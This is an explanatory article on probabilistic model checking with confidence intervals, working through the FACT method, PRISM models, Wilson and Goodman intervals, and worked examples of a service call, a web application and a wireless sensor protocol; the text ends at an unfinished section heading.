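# Probabilistic model checking with confidence intervals for systems with learned components

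## What does a probabilistic model checker compute, and where do its probabilities come from?

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a system is to meet a stated requirement. An engineer models the system as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them and writes the requirement in a formal language. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the answer from the model and the requirement. Engineers have applied the technique to communication protocols, web services, security protocols and robot planning, and biologists have applied it to networks of chemical reactions. The answer follows mathematically from the model, but its accuracy for the real system depends on the model's probabilities, which in most applications are estimated from data.

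*Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2015) introduced FACT, a method that takes observed counts instead of estimated probabilities and returns a range for the answer at a stated level of confidence. The method is appealing for systems with a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour comes from fitting to data, such as a neural image classifier, because developers routinely count the errors of such parts on test sets. The strength of the guarantee this range provides depends on some details of how model checkers work.

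### A service call as a Markov chain

The simplest model these tools analyse is the Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state. For each state, it specifies the probabilities of moving to each other state or staying put at the next step, and these add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps.

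*FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) uses a four-state chain small enough to solve by hand. A client calls a remote service. The call succeeds with probability x₁ or times out with probability x₂ = 1 − x₁. After a timeout, the client retries with probability 0.1 and otherwise gives up, which counts as failure. Success and failure are absorbing states, which the chain never leaves.

PRISM, an open-source model checker that a team led from the University of Oxford develops, has its own language for such models. The service call looks like this in it:

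```
dtmc
const double x;          // probability of a timeout
module service
  s : [0..3] init 0;     // 0 invoke, 1 success, 2 timeout, 3 fail
  [] s=0 -> 1-x:(s'=1) + x:(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> 0.1:(s'=0) + 0.9:(s'=3);
  [] s=1 | s=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

Each line with an arrow gives a condition on the left and the possible updates, with their probabilities, on the right. The keyword at the top stands for "discrete-time Markov chain". Storm, the other widely used tool, does the same kind of analysis.

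Rewards make the models more useful. A reward is a non-negative number attached to a state or transition, and the model checker adds up the rewards along each path. Despite the name, a reward often represents something used up, such as energy, money or time. With a reward of 1 on the invoke state, the expected total is the average number of attempts per call.

The other addition is choice. In a Markov decision process (MDP), a controller or an adversary decides some of the steps. A strategy is a rule that fixes every decision, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain. Suppose the client, rather than chance, determines whether to retry after each timeout. If it never retries, the call fails with probability x₂. If it always retries, the call eventually succeeds and the failure probability is zero, as long as x₁ is above zero. A model checker reports the best and worst cases over all strategies,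 and which one matters depends on who makes the choice. If an adversary or an unpredictable environment makes it, the requirement has to hold under every strategy.

### Writing down the requirement

Requirements for Markov chains are usually written as formulas in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). A formula sets a bound on the probability that the system's path meets a condition. The basic conditions are "X a", which means that a holds in the next state; "a U b", read "a until b", which means that b holds at some point and a holds at every step before it; and "F b", which means that b holds eventually. A number attached to U or F limits how many steps the system can take before b holds. An extension of the logic adds an operator R for expected rewards.

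| Requirement for the service call | Formula |
|---|---|
| It fails with probability below 0.03 | P<0.03 [ F fail ] |
| It succeeds at the first attempt with probability at least 0.95 | P≥0.95 [ F≤1 success ] |
| It succeeds with no timeout on the way with probability at least 0.95 | P≥0.95 [ ¬timeout U success ] |
| It takes at most 1.1 attempts on average | R≤1.1 [ F (success ∨ fail) ] |

A model checker decides whether a bound holds by computing the probability or expected reward and comparing it with the bound. Users can therefore ask for the number directly by writing P=? or R=? in place of the bound.

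### The failure probability by hand

Write f for the probability that a call starting in the invoke state ends in failure, and t for the same probability starting from the timeout state. From invoke, the only way to fail leads through a timeout. From timeout, the client gives up with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.1 it is back where it began:

f = x₂ · t

t = 0.9 + 0.1 · f

Substituting the second line into the first gives f = 0.9x₂ + 0.1x₂ · f, and so f = 0.9x₂ / (1 − 0.1x₂). Multiplying top and bottom by ten and replacing the resulting 10 in the denominator with 10x₁ + 10x₂, which is the same number, produces the form that Calinescu and colleagues print:

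f = 9x₂ / (10x₁ + 9x₂)

They suppose that in 3,872 observed calls, the service completed successfully 3,747 times and timed out 125 times. The natural estimate of x₂ is then 125 / 3,872, or about 0.0323, which gives a failure probability of 1,125 / 38,595, or about 0.029. The failure probability is slightly lower than x₂ because some timed-out calls are retried. The expected number of attempts is 1 / (1 − 0.1x₂), or about 1.003.

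The same method works for a chain with thousands of states. The model checker sets up one linear equation per state for the probability of reaching a target state. This probability is 1 in the target states and 0 in states from which no path leads to a target. In every other state, it is the average of the successor states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If all transition probabilities are fixed numbers, the equations have exactly one solution. For properties with a step limit, the model checker repeatedly multiplies by the matrix of transition probabilities instead of solving equations.

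### Leaving the probabilities as unknowns

A tool can also keep x₁ and x₂ as variables, as the hand calculation did until its last line. A parametric Markov chain is a Markov chain in which some transition probabilities are variables. Parametric model checking derives a formula for the property from this chain. The formula, called the property expression, is a ratio of two polynomials in the variables. Users can then substitute values into it without running the model checker again, or search for the values that give the best or worst result for the property.

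The standard algorithm removes states one at a time. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (Junges, Ábrahám and colleagues, 2019) breaks it into two operations. To bypass a state, the algorithm gives each of its predecessors a direct transition to each of its successors, with a probability equal to the product of the two probabilities it replaces. If a direct transition already exists, the algorithm adds the product to that transition's probability. To remove a loop from a state to itself, it divides the state's other outgoing probabilities by one minus the loop's probability. The division is valid because a chain that can leave a state will eventually leave it with probability one.

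In the service call, only the timeout state needs bypassing. Its one predecessor is invoke, and its successors are invoke and fail. Bypassing it adds a loop on invoke with probability 0.1x₂ and a direct transition from invoke to fail with probability 0.9x₂. Removing the loop divides the probability of the direct transition by 1 − 0.1x₂, which gives the expression derived above. As Junges and colleagues point out, this is a form of Gaussian elimination on the equations. The difference is that the algorithm can discard a state as soon as no transitions lead to it.

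The size of the expressions is a problem. Conrado Daws's method, the earliest, turned the chain into a finite automaton and then into a regular expression. *Probabilistic reachability for parametric Markov models* (Hahn, Hermanns and Zhang, 2010) identified the growth of that regular expression as the bottleneck. State elimination is sensitive to the order in which states are removed, and cancelling common factors from large polynomials is slow. According to PRISM's *Parametric Model Checking*, the tool offers several elimination orders and can merge equivalent states beforehand to save time and memory. Its results are exact, without rounding.

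A second example from Junges and colleagues shows that a verdict can depend heavily on the input probabilities. An algorithm by Knuth and Yao simulates a six-sided die by flipping coins. If it alternates between two coins that land heads with probabilities p and q, the chance of throwing a "two" is p(1 − q)(1 − p) / (1 − pq). This is 1/6 for fair coins and 1/10 for coins with p = 2/5 and q = 7/10. A requirement that a "two" come up with probability above 3/20 therefore holds for the fair coins and fails for the biased ones, though the chain has the same structure in both cases.

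### Why a single estimate can mislead

Estimates of transition probabilities come from logs, monitoring of a running system, or expert judgement. Modellers usually insert the best single value, the point estimate, and check whether the model meets the requirement. For the service call, a value of 0.029 satisfies the requirement P<0.03 [ F fail ].

The verdict is fragile. If 129 of the 3,872 observations had been timeouts instead of 125, the failure probability would have been just above 0.03 and the verdict would have been the opposite. Even if the service is perfectly steady, chance alone gives such a count a standard deviation of about 11 from one period of observation to the next. So the data are compatible both with a service that meets the requirement and with one that breaks it, which the figure 0.029 alone does not show.

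Estimation errors can also grow or shrink during verification. Calinescu and colleagues warn that verification may amplify them because Markov models are nonlinear. In the service call as it stands, an error of 0.01 in x₂ near the observed values changes f by only about 0.009. But if the client retries with probability 0.99, then f = 0.01x₂ / (1 − 0.99x₂). For a bad service that nearly always times out, raising x₂ from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the failure probability from 0.33 to 0.50. For a good service, raising x₂ from 0.03 to 0.04 changes it by only about 0.0001. A steep linear function would also amplify errors, but in a nonlinear one the amplification depends on the unknown probability itself, so no fixed safety margin on the answer is adequate.

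Calinescu and colleagues met the problem in a model of the Low-power Wireless Bus, a protocol for networks of battery-powered sensors. The designer has to choose a round period, the time between one communication round and the next. A long period saves energy in normal operation, but it lengthens the time that a node must keep its radio on at start-up, and that time varies roughly as the period divided by the cube of the probability that a node receives a schedule message. If that probability is 0.7 instead of 0.8, start-up takes about half as long again. From 1,000 simulated transmissions they obtained a point estimate of 0.794, on which periods from 6,000 to 20,000 milliseconds met both energy requirements. Their 99% confidence interval supported only 8,000 to 14,000. (The interval formula printed in the same paper, applied to the same counts, moves the upper end to about 17,000, still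 short of 20,000.)

The true probability in that simulation was 0.8, and at 0.8 the start-up requirement holds for a period of 20,000 milliseconds. The point estimate therefore happened to be right about the upper end. The designer of a real network would not know the true value, so they could not tell whether the estimate was right.

### What a confidence interval means

A confidence interval for a property is a range computed from the observations by a procedure with a known success rate. The confidence level, written 1 − α, is the share of repetitions of the whole procedure in which the interval would contain the true value, and α is the error level. (The FACT tool paper of 2016 writes α for the confidence level.) If a hundred teams independently observed the same service and computed 95% intervals for its failure probability, about 95 of the intervals would contain the true value, or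 more if the method is conservative. The other teams could not tell from their own data that their intervals had missed it.

The 0.029 describes calls to the service, of which about 29 in a thousand fail, while the 95% describes the method that produced the interval. The 95% is not the probability that the requirement holds. The service's true failure probability is a fixed number, either below 0.03 or not. Assigning a probability to its being below 0.03 requires a prior distribution, a description of how plausible each value was before the data arrived, and a confidence interval doesn't use one. Calinescu and colleagues define confidence correctly, but they confuse the two probabilities in one place, where they describe the wireless requirements as "satisfied with probability 0.99".

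A requirement holds at the stated confidence level if the whole interval satisfies its bound, and it fails at that level if the whole interval violates the bound. If the bound falls inside the interval, the result is inconclusive. For the service call with a limit of 0.03, the point estimate met the requirement, but the result is inconclusive because any sensible interval at the usual confidence levels contains 0.03.

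### Three sources of error

The interval accounts only for error from having too few observations. More data make it narrower, in principle as narrow as one likes.

The structure of the model can also be wrong. The chain for the service call uses the same timeout probability for first attempts and retries. If timeouts come from an overloaded server, a retry a moment later will probably meet the same overload. Suppose that a first attempt times out with probability 0.0323, as before, but a retry times out half the time. The failure probability is then 0.0306, which exceeds the limit of 0.03 even with no sampling error. Collecting more counts and pooling them into one x₂ would only narrow the interval around a wrong answer. Paterson (2019), in *Observation-enhanced verification of operational processes*, points out that the assumptions needed to model complex real-world processes introduce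 their own errors. Calinescu and colleagues think that one can typically get the structure of a model right and that the probabilities are the hard part. This is reasonable for conventional software, whose states and transitions can often be read off the code, although you can't tell from the code whether one timeout makes the next more likely.

The system may also change. The counts describe the service only during the weeks when they were recorded. After a software update, or with twice as many users, x₂ may have a different value. A correct interval for the old value does not apply to the new one, because the confidence level is defined for repetitions under identical conditions.

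All three are harder to dismiss when a component is learned. Its error rate can vary greatly with the situation, so an engineer may need separate counts for fog, glare and darkness, with little data for the rare conditions. A neural network has no readable control flow from which to derive a model's states. When a camera sends it many frames a second, consecutive images are nearly the same, so one mistake is likely to be followed by another. The conditions of use also drift away from those of the test data, and developers retrain the network, after which the old counts no longer describe the component in the system.

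## How does FACT compute a confidence interval for a verified property?

FACT first uses parametric model checking in PRISM to derive an expression for the property in terms of the unknown transition probabilities. It then uses a standard statistical method to compute an interval for each of these probabilities from counts. An optimiser finds the expression's minimum and maximum over those intervals. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the true value of the property must lie between this minimum and maximum. An optional search may then narrow the result.

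### What FACT takes as input

The user supplies a parametric Markov chain, a property, the observed counts and one or more confidence levels. FACT reads the chain in PRISM's language with one addition, a declaration that attaches counts to a set of unknown probabilities. For the service call, this declaration and one changed line in the module are enough:

```
param double x = 3747 125;            // observed successes, timeouts
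  [] s=0 -> x1:(s'=1) + x2:(s'=2);
```

The counts have to include every transition out of the state during the observation period. If a line of the model applies to several states, those states share the unknown probabilities, and the user pools their counts. A model can have several such sets of unknowns. In the tool paper, Calinescu and colleagues require only that different sets be statistically independent.

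FACT accepts queries of the form P=? with the operators X, U and F, with or without a step limit, provided the P operators are not nested. It also handles four kinds of expected reward: the reward at a given step, the total up to a given step, the total until the chain reaches a target, and the long-run average. It analyses only Markov chains, so it can handle an MDP only after a strategy has fixed every choice.

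A smaller command-line program automates only the statistical part. Its web page, *The FACT Confidence Interval Synthesiser*, shows a sample input file with a property expression, a range of confidence levels from 0.85 to 0.99, and then the counts for each state. For each confidence level, the program prints the interval's two ends, the number of search steps and the running time.

### From counts to a verdict

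PRISM derives the expression once per property, because the expression doesn't depend on the counts. For the service call's failure probability, the expression is 9x₂ / (10x₁ + 9x₂), the same one worked out by hand earlier.

FACT then needs intervals for x₁ and x₂. Suppose that a share f of N visits to a state led to a particular outcome, and that the outcome's true probability is p. In large samples, f has an approximately normal distribution around p, with standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/N). The Wilson interval contains every value of p that is within z standard deviations of f:

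|f − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/N)

The multiplier z depends on the confidence level. It is 1.96 for 95% and 2.58 for 99%. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

( f + z²/2N ± z · √( f(1 − f)/N + z²/4N² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/N )

Calinescu and colleagues give this formula in a slightly different arrangement. Many textbooks give the simpler interval f ± z · √(f(1 − f)/N), which works poorly for rare events. If an outcome never occurs in the sample, f is zero and the simpler interval shrinks to the single point zero, although the outcome may well be possible. Wang (2008), in *Exact confidence coefficients of simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions*, proved that for this reason the simpler interval's coverage, the share of repetitions in which it contains the true value, can come arbitrarily close to zero. The Wilson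 interval for an outcome that never occurred in 1,000 observations runs from 0 to about 0.0038 at the 95% level.

For the service call, f is 125/3,872, and the 95% interval for x₂ runs from 0.0272 to 0.0383. Since x₁ = 1 − x₂, the interval for x₁ runs from 0.9617 to 0.9728. The failure probability rises with x₂, so its smallest and largest values are at the ends of the x₂ interval. This gives a 95% interval for the failure probability from 0.0245 to 0.0346.

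With this interval, the verdict is "satisfied" for a limit of 0.04 on the failure probability, "violated" for a limit of 0.02, and undecided for the original limit of 0.03. If the verdict is undecided, the engineer can change the design or collect more data, though Calinescu and colleagues note that the number of observations needed may be impractical.

### The main proposition and its proof

The service call has only one unknown, because x₁ determines x₂. With several states, the individual confidence levels have to be combined into one, and Calinescu and colleagues give a proposition for doing this.

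Take all states whose unknown outgoing probabilities appear in the property expression. For each such state i, suppose that a set of simultaneous confidence intervals is available, meaning intervals that contain all of the state's outgoing probabilities at once with probability at least 1 − αᵢ. Suppose also that the data for different states are independent. Let a and b be the minimum and maximum of the expression over all values inside the intervals, with the probabilities out of each state adding up to one. Then [a, b] is a confidence interval for the property at the level

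1 − α = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂) ⋯ (1 − αₘ)

where m is the number of states involved.

The proof starts with a single state i. The probability that its intervals contain all its true probabilities is at least 1 − αᵢ. Because the data are independent, the probability that this happens in every state is at least the product above. When it does, the true probabilities satisfy every constraint of the optimisation, since they lie inside the intervals and add up to one. The true value of the property is therefore one of the values that the optimiser minimises and maximises over, so it lies between a and b.

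The interval for the property can contain the true value even if one of the transition probabilities lies outside its own interval, for instance because two errors cancel out. So if the assumptions hold, the actual coverage is at least the stated level and usually higher.

Requiring the probabilities to add up to one can make the confidence interval noticeably narrower. In a web application that Calinescu and colleagues analyse, the probability of handling a request without the database or the file server increases with both the share of requests for dynamic content and the share for static content. Without the requirement, the optimiser could raise both shares to their upper limits at once, even though one share can grow only if the other outcomes become less likely.

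### Dividing the error level among states

The user chooses α, but the proposition needs a separate αᵢ for each state. FACT starts by giving all states the same level. With two states and an overall confidence of 95%, each state's level is √0.95, or about 97.5%.

Giving every state the same confidence level often makes the property's interval wider than necessary. Calinescu and colleagues give the example of a property equal to 0.9x₁ + 0.0001y₂, where the two variables belong to different states. Uncertainty about y₂ hardly affects the result, so its interval can be very wide. If x₁ gets a confidence level of 95.1% and y₂ gets 99.9%, the product is still 95%. With equal numbers of observations, the property's interval is then about 12% narrower than it would be with equal levels. Unequal levels can also help when the states have different numbers of observations.

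FACT searches for a better division by hill climbing. At each step it picks two states at random, multiplies the confidence level of one by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and divides the other by the same number, which keeps their product the same. It then recomputes all the intervals, including the minimum and maximum of the expression, and keeps the result if it is the narrowest so far. It stops after a set number of consecutive steps without improvement. In the published pseudocode, each step starts from the most recent levels even if they gave a wider interval, so the procedure is closer to a random walk that saves its best result than to ordinary hill climbing. The pseudocode also uses [0, 1] as the initial best interval. This works for probabilities, but an expected reward needs an initial interval with no upper limit, because otherwise the search would reject every interval wider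 than one.

The search is off by default because it repeats the slow optimisation many times. In the tool paper, Calinescu and colleagues recommend switching it on when the limit in the requirement falls inside the interval.

### The web application

Calinescu and colleagues' main worked example is the web application, which has a proxy server, a web server, an application server and several caches. Its developers want to know if at least 2% of requests are handled without the web server or the file server, as this would justify keeping a cache. In the Markov chain, a request avoids both servers only by going from the initial state to the file cache and being answered there. The property expression is therefore the product of two probabilities, x₂ · y₂.

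| State | Observed transitions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | 2,705 to the web server, 3,174 to the file cache, 5 to "server unavailable" | 5,884 |
| File cache | 2,975 to the file server, 187 to a successful response, 12 to "too many connections" | 3,174 |

The estimate of y₂ is 3,174/5,884, or 0.539, and the estimate of x₂ is 187/3,174, or 0.059. Their product increases with both variables, so its minimum is the product of the two lower bounds and its maximum is the product of the two upper bounds. Using a 97.5% confidence level for each state, Calinescu and colleagues obtain a 95% confidence interval of [0.0195, 0.0461]. The result is undecided because this interval contains the threshold of 0.02. After 85 steps of hill climbing, the interval is [0.0208, 0.0449], and the verdict changes to "satisfied".

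Putting the same counts into the formula that they print gives much narrower intervals:

| | x₂ | y₂ | x₂ · y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed, equal levels | 0.0386 to 0.0805 | 0.5069 to 0.5718 | 0.0195 to 0.0461 |
| Recalculated, equal levels | 0.0502 to 0.0690 | 0.5249 to 0.5539 | 0.0264 to 0.0382 |
| As printed, after hill climbing | not given | not given | 0.0208 to 0.0449 |
| Recalculated, best division | 0.0511 to 0.0679 | 0.5215 to 0.5572 | 0.0266 to 0.0378 |

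In the recalculation, the requirement is satisfied from the start. The best division of the error level gives about 4.4% to the file cache and about 0.6% to the initial state. It narrows the interval by about 5%, which doesn't change the verdict.

The printed intervals for x₂ and y₂ match the formula to within 0.0001 if only the z in front of the square root is replaced by z². At the level used here, z is 2.24 and z² is 5.00. The same replacement reproduces the paper's upper limit of 14,000 milliseconds for the round period in the wireless network. Intervals this wide are safe but wider than necessary, because a multiplier of 5 corresponds to an error level below one in a million for each probability, while the calculation called for 2.5%. The extra width would leave engineers with undecided results that their data could have settled.

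The example also shows that building the interval from separate parts makes it wider. Every request that reached the file cache came from the initial state, so the two estimates multiply to 187/5,884, the share of all requests that the file cache answered. A Wilson interval computed directly from those two numbers is [0.0276, 0.0366] at the 95% level, about a quarter narrower than the recalculated interval with equal levels. FACT's interval is wider because it has to allow for both probabilities being at their lower ends at once, or both at their upper ends, even though sampling errors rarely put both estimates that far off in the same direction. But working from separate parts lets FACT combine counts from different sources and reuse them when the engineer changes the model or asks about another property.

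### States with three or more outcomes

The proposition requires simultaneous intervals for each state. Calinescu and colleagues describe the intervals from their formula as simultaneous and attribute it to Kwong and Iglewicz's *On Singular Multivariate Normal Distribution and Its Applications* (1996), but the formula is the Wilson interval for a single proportion. This makes no difference for a state with two outcomes, because the two intervals are mirror images, so either both contain their true probabilities or neither does.

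With three outcomes, the intervals can miss their true values in different repetitions. If the outcomes are equally likely and the sample is large, three individual 95% intervals all contain their true values in only about 88% of repetitions under the normal approximation. Kwong and Iglewicz use the joint distribution of all the outcomes, in which a higher count for one outcome means lower counts for the others. For three equally likely outcomes, the multiplier that gives 95% joint coverage is about 2.34, while the formula in the FACT paper would use 1.96. As printed, the formula therefore doesn't give simultaneous intervals for three or more outcomes.

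The problem doesn't affect the web application example because its expression uses only one probability from each state, so a single-proportion interval is enough. Other properties of the same application use two probabilities from one state, and the shortfall matters for them. If the published intervals are generally as wide as those in the example, their extra width more than makes up for the shortfall, but an engineer who programs the formula as printed will get intervals without that extra width.

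*On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (Goodman, 1965) provides the standard remedy. For a state with k outcomes, each interval gets an error level of αᵢ/k instead of αᵢ. By the Bonferroni inequality, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability that any of the k intervals misses the true probability is at most αᵢ. For three outcomes at 95%, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.39, which makes the intervals about 22% wider. Goodman's method also allows unequal error levels that add up to αᵢ, so an outcome to which the property is sensitive can get a larger share of the error and a narrower interval.

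Goodman compared his intervals with an older method on records of 870 machines that had failed in ten different ways. At a nominal error level of 10%, his intervals were about a third shorter in large samples. The older intervals were so wide that their real error level was below 0.2%.

Both methods rely on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate for very rare outcomes. Wang calculated the exact minimum coverage of Quesenberry and Hurst's method, the older of the two, for the first two of three outcomes. At a nominal 95%, it was between 0.766 and 0.775 for every sample size she tried from 5 to 100. The minimum occurred where two outcomes had very small probabilities, about 0.0013 each for a sample of 100. With such probabilities, most samples contain neither outcome. If one of them occurs even once, the lower end of its interval is above the true probability, so the interval doesn't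 contain it.

The Quesenberry–Hurst intervals are wider than those of the FACT formula at the same nominal level, so the FACT formula's coverage can be no higher at that point. With two rare outcomes, its coverage can fall to about 70%. Goodman's correction raises this to only about 77%. A larger sample does not remove the problem, because the worst case moves to a smaller probability.

Failures in the web application are rare. In the sample file on the tool's web page, one outcome has no occurrences in 10,000 observations, another has 2 in 5,963 and a third has 1 in 2,547. For counts this small, the Clopper–Pearson interval is a better choice because it uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation, so its coverage never falls below the stated level. Dividing αᵢ by the number of outcomes makes a set of these intervals simultaneous.

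### Counts from the same runs

The proof multiplies the confidence levels of different states, which requires independent data. Calinescu and colleagues justify this by the memoryless property of Markov chains, which guarantees only that the next transition out of a state does not depend on how the system got there. The numbers of observations in different states can still be dependent. In the web application, for example, the outcomes in the initial state determined the sample size for the file cache, which has 3,174 observations because exactly that many requests went there from the initial state.

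We can picture each state as having its own deck of cards, shuffled independently of the others. Each visit to a state turns over the next card in its deck, which determines where the system goes next. The number of cards turned over in one deck can still depend on the cards in another.

In the example this does no harm, because whatever happens in the initial state, the file cache's counts are an ordinary sample of known size, and its interval has the right coverage for that size. The probability that both intervals are correct is still at least the product of their confidence levels. Loops are harder to handle because a state's sample size can depend on its own outcomes. For example, if a client retries after a timeout, the number of calls depends on how many of them timed out. The effect is small in large samples, but the proof no longer covers this case exactly.

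Two changes restore the guarantee. The engineer can decide in advance how many transitions to use from each state, observe until every state has reached its number, and ignore any extra transitions. The engineer can also add the states' error levels instead of multiplying their confidence levels, so that α = α₁ + α₂ + ⋯ + αₘ. By the Bonferroni inequality, the result then holds even if the intervals of different states are dependent, provided that each state's intervals are correct on their own. For two states at 95% overall, adding the error levels lowers each one from 2.53% to 2.50% and widens the intervals by only about 0.2%.

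Neither change helps if the real system has memory that the model lacks, as with the overloaded server. The cards within a deck are then dependent, so even a fixed number of them carries less information than the formula assumes.

### Choosing the narrowest interval

The proposition holds for any division of the error level that is fixed before the data are known. Hill climbing tries many divisions on the same data and keeps the one that gives the narrowest interval. Each interval on its own misses the true value with probability at most α, but the narrowest may miss it more often than the rest, and the proof does not cover an interval selected in this way.

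The loss of coverage from the search is bounded. The states' confidence levels multiply to 1 − α and none exceeds one, so no state has a level below 1 − α. Every interval the search tries for a state therefore contains that state's interval at level 1 − α. If these smaller intervals all contain their true probabilities, the final result is correct whichever division the search picks. With independent data, this happens with probability at least (1 − α) to the power m, where m is the number of states. For a nominal 95%, the coverage after the search is at least 90% with two states and at least 77% with five, the number of sets of unknowns in the web application.

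In large samples, the actual loss is probably much smaller than these figures suggest, because the best division depends on the standard errors and the sensitivity of the expression, both of which barely change from one large sample to another. Rare outcomes are again the exception, because one additional failure can change an interval's width considerably.

To keep the full guarantee, the engineer has to fix the division in advance. They can use an earlier version of the system or a small pilot sample to find out which probabilities matter most. They can also split the logs, run the hill climbing on the first part, and use the resulting levels to compute the final interval from the second part. This leaves less data for the final interval, and since the search gained only about 5% in the recalculated example, an equal division will often be the better choice.

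The same problem arises when an engineer collects more data after an undecided result and checks again. If the verdict can come from any of five successive 95% intervals, the probability that at least one of them misses the true value may be as high as 25%. The engineer can avoid this by planning the number of checks beforehand and dividing α among them, so that each of five checks would use an error level of 1%.

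### Local extrema

The proposition requires the true minimum and maximum of the property expression. Many optimisation methods start at one point and move in whatever direction improves the value until no small step helps, so they can stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest value overall. The interval for the property is then too narrow, which is unsafe because a requirement can appear satisfied when part of the true range violates it.

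The coin-flipping algorithm for a die shows how this can happen. If the second coin is fair, the probability of throwing a "two" is p(1 − p)/(2 − p), where p is the first coin's probability of heads. Suppose the data show only that p is between 0.3 and 0.9. The expression equals 0.124 at p = 0.3, rises to 0.172 near p = 0.59, and falls to 0.082 at p = 0.9. A search for the minimum that starts left of the peak ends at 0.124 and misses the true minimum of 0.082. A requirement that a "two" come up with probability at least 0.1 would then appear satisfied, although it is violated when p is near 0.9.

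In the tool paper, Calinescu and colleagues call this step a convex optimisation problem. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so the difficulty would not arise in minimisation. But property expressions are not always convex, and even the product x₂ · y₂ is not. In their earlier article, Calinescu and colleagues report that they configured YALMIP, the optimisation toolbox that FACT uses, to run YALMIP's built-in global solver, which uses branch and bound. The solver divides the region of possible values into smaller boxes, computes a bound on the expression in each box, and discards the boxes that cannot contain a better value than the best one found so far.

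Branch and bound suits this problem, but it stops once the remaining gap is small enough, so its result can be slightly off. The sample output in *The FACT Confidence Interval Synthesiser* seems to show such an error. For the probability of successfully handling a request, the upper end of the interval falls from 0.99999986 at 94% confidence to 0.9999972 at 95%. A higher confidence level widens the intervals for the transition probabilities, so the true maximum cannot fall unless the confidence level is divided differently among the states. Each line of the output reports 51 search steps, which suggests that the search never improved on the equal division. The discrepancy is less than 0.000003, which is harmless for a requirement of 0.995, though it is in the unsafe direction.

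The remedy is to report the outer limit the solver has proved instead of the best value it has found. The interval is then at worst slightly too wide. No solver is needed if the expression always rises or always falls in each variable and the variables can move independently, because its extreme values are then at the ends of the variables' intervals.

The expression must also be valid over the entire region. If the service's client retries after every timeout, its probability of eventual success is x₁ / (1 − x₂). This equals 1 whenever x₁ is above zero, but it is undefined at x₁ = 0, where the actual probability is zero. An interval for an outcome that was never observed always includes zero, so an engineer has to check such cases separately.

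The web application still meets its requirement after all of these corrections. With an error level of 2.5% for each state, fixed in advance and divided by three for the three outcomes, Goodman's intervals give [0.0255, 0.0395] for x₂ · y₂, which is entirely above 0.02. The minimum and maximum are exact because the product increases in both variables.

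## How many observations does a useful interval need, and what does it cost to compute?

A few thousand observations are often enough if the limit in a requirement is well away from the property's true value. If the limit is close to the true value, or the permitted failure rate is very low, it can take tens or hundreds of thousands. Computing time is rarely a problem. In the published examples, FACT took between half a second and about ten minutes per interval.

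### The web application with known probabilities

Calinescu and colleagues tested FACT on simulated data. They wrote a simulator of the web application with fixed transition probabilities, and gave FACT only the counts of the transitions that the simulator took. They then calculated each property's true value from the fixed probabilities and compared it with FACT's interval. These probabilities differ from those in the worked example; the file cache answers about 58% of the requests that reach it, instead of 6%.

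They used data sets of 5,000, 10,000, 25,000 and 100,000 observations and confidence levels from 85% to 99%. The true values below follow from their published expressions and probabilities.

| Requirement | Limit | True value | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle requests without the database or the file server | at least 0.65 | 0.700 | With 10,000 observations, established at 94% confidence but not at 95% |
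| Handle requests successfully | at least 0.995 | 0.9993 | With 10,000, not established even at 85%; with 25,000, established at 95%; with 100,000, at 99% |
| Handle requests successfully within four operations | at least 0.88 | 0.917 | With 10,000, established at 99% |

Calinescu and colleagues attribute the different data needs to the distance between each requirement's limit and the true value. This explains the requirement on successful handling, whose limit is only 0.004 from the true value. It doesn't explain why the four-operation requirement was easier to establish than the one on avoiding the database and file server, since the four-operation limit is closer to the true value. That difference comes from the file cache, whose hit rate accounts for about half of the uncertainty in how many requests avoid the two servers. The hit rate hardly affects the number of operations, because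 a request usually finishes within four whether the cache answers it or passes it on.

### How the width depends on the amount of data

An interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving it takes four times as much data. Showing that a probability p is on the right side of a limit at distance d takes roughly z²p(1 − p)/d² observations, where z is the multiplier in the Wilson interval. The service call had an estimated failure probability of 0.029 and a limit of 0.03. Showing that the probability is below the limit at 95% confidence would take about 140,000 calls, 36 times the 3,872 observed, even if the share of timeouts stayed the same.

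The published experiments make the need for data look greater than it is. For the requirement on avoiding the database and file server, the 95% interval before hill climbing was [0.6439, 0.7429]. The counts in the sample file of *The FACT Confidence Interval Synthesiser* reproduce the widths at 90%, 95% and 99% almost exactly, but only if the multiplier is z², as in the worked example, instead of z, and the error level is divided among all five sets of unknowns, although the expression uses only three. With the printed formula and three sets, the same counts give a narrower 95% interval of about [0.676, 0.712].

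The published interval is 2.8 times as wide as this, and narrowing it to the same width by collecting more data would take nearly eight times as many observations. With the narrower intervals, about 2,000 requests would be enough to show whether the requirement is met in most repetitions. Raising the confidence level also widens the interval less than the article suggests. Calinescu and colleagues found 99% intervals at least twice as wide as 85% intervals, but the printed formula gives a ratio of about 1.5 for this property.

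### The wireless network

For the wireless protocol, the article's expressions give a true range of acceptable round periods from about 6,600 to 20,600 milliseconds. Every period that FACT's interval supported (8,000 to 14,000) was therefore acceptable, and the range from the point estimate (6,000 to 20,000) wrongly included only periods below about 6,600.

A designer who followed the interval would choose the more cautious setting of 14,000 milliseconds, at which a node has its radio on for about 2.5% of the time in normal operation. At 20,000 milliseconds, the radio would be on for about 1.8% of the time.

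Neither case study measures coverage, the proportion of intervals that contain the true value over many data sets. Their comparisons with true values show only that the intervals were in the right place for a few data sets. To estimate coverage, one could generate, say, a thousand independent data sets from the same simulator and count how many of the intervals contain the true value. Calinescu and colleagues came close to this when they repeated the web experiment with 100 random choices of the transition probabilities. This gave 1,000 intervals for five properties and two confidence levels, but they reported only widths, hill-climbing gains and times. The published intervals are so wide that nearly all of the 1,000 probably contained the true value, so a count would probably have shown that they were wider than necessary.

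### Why rare failures are expensive

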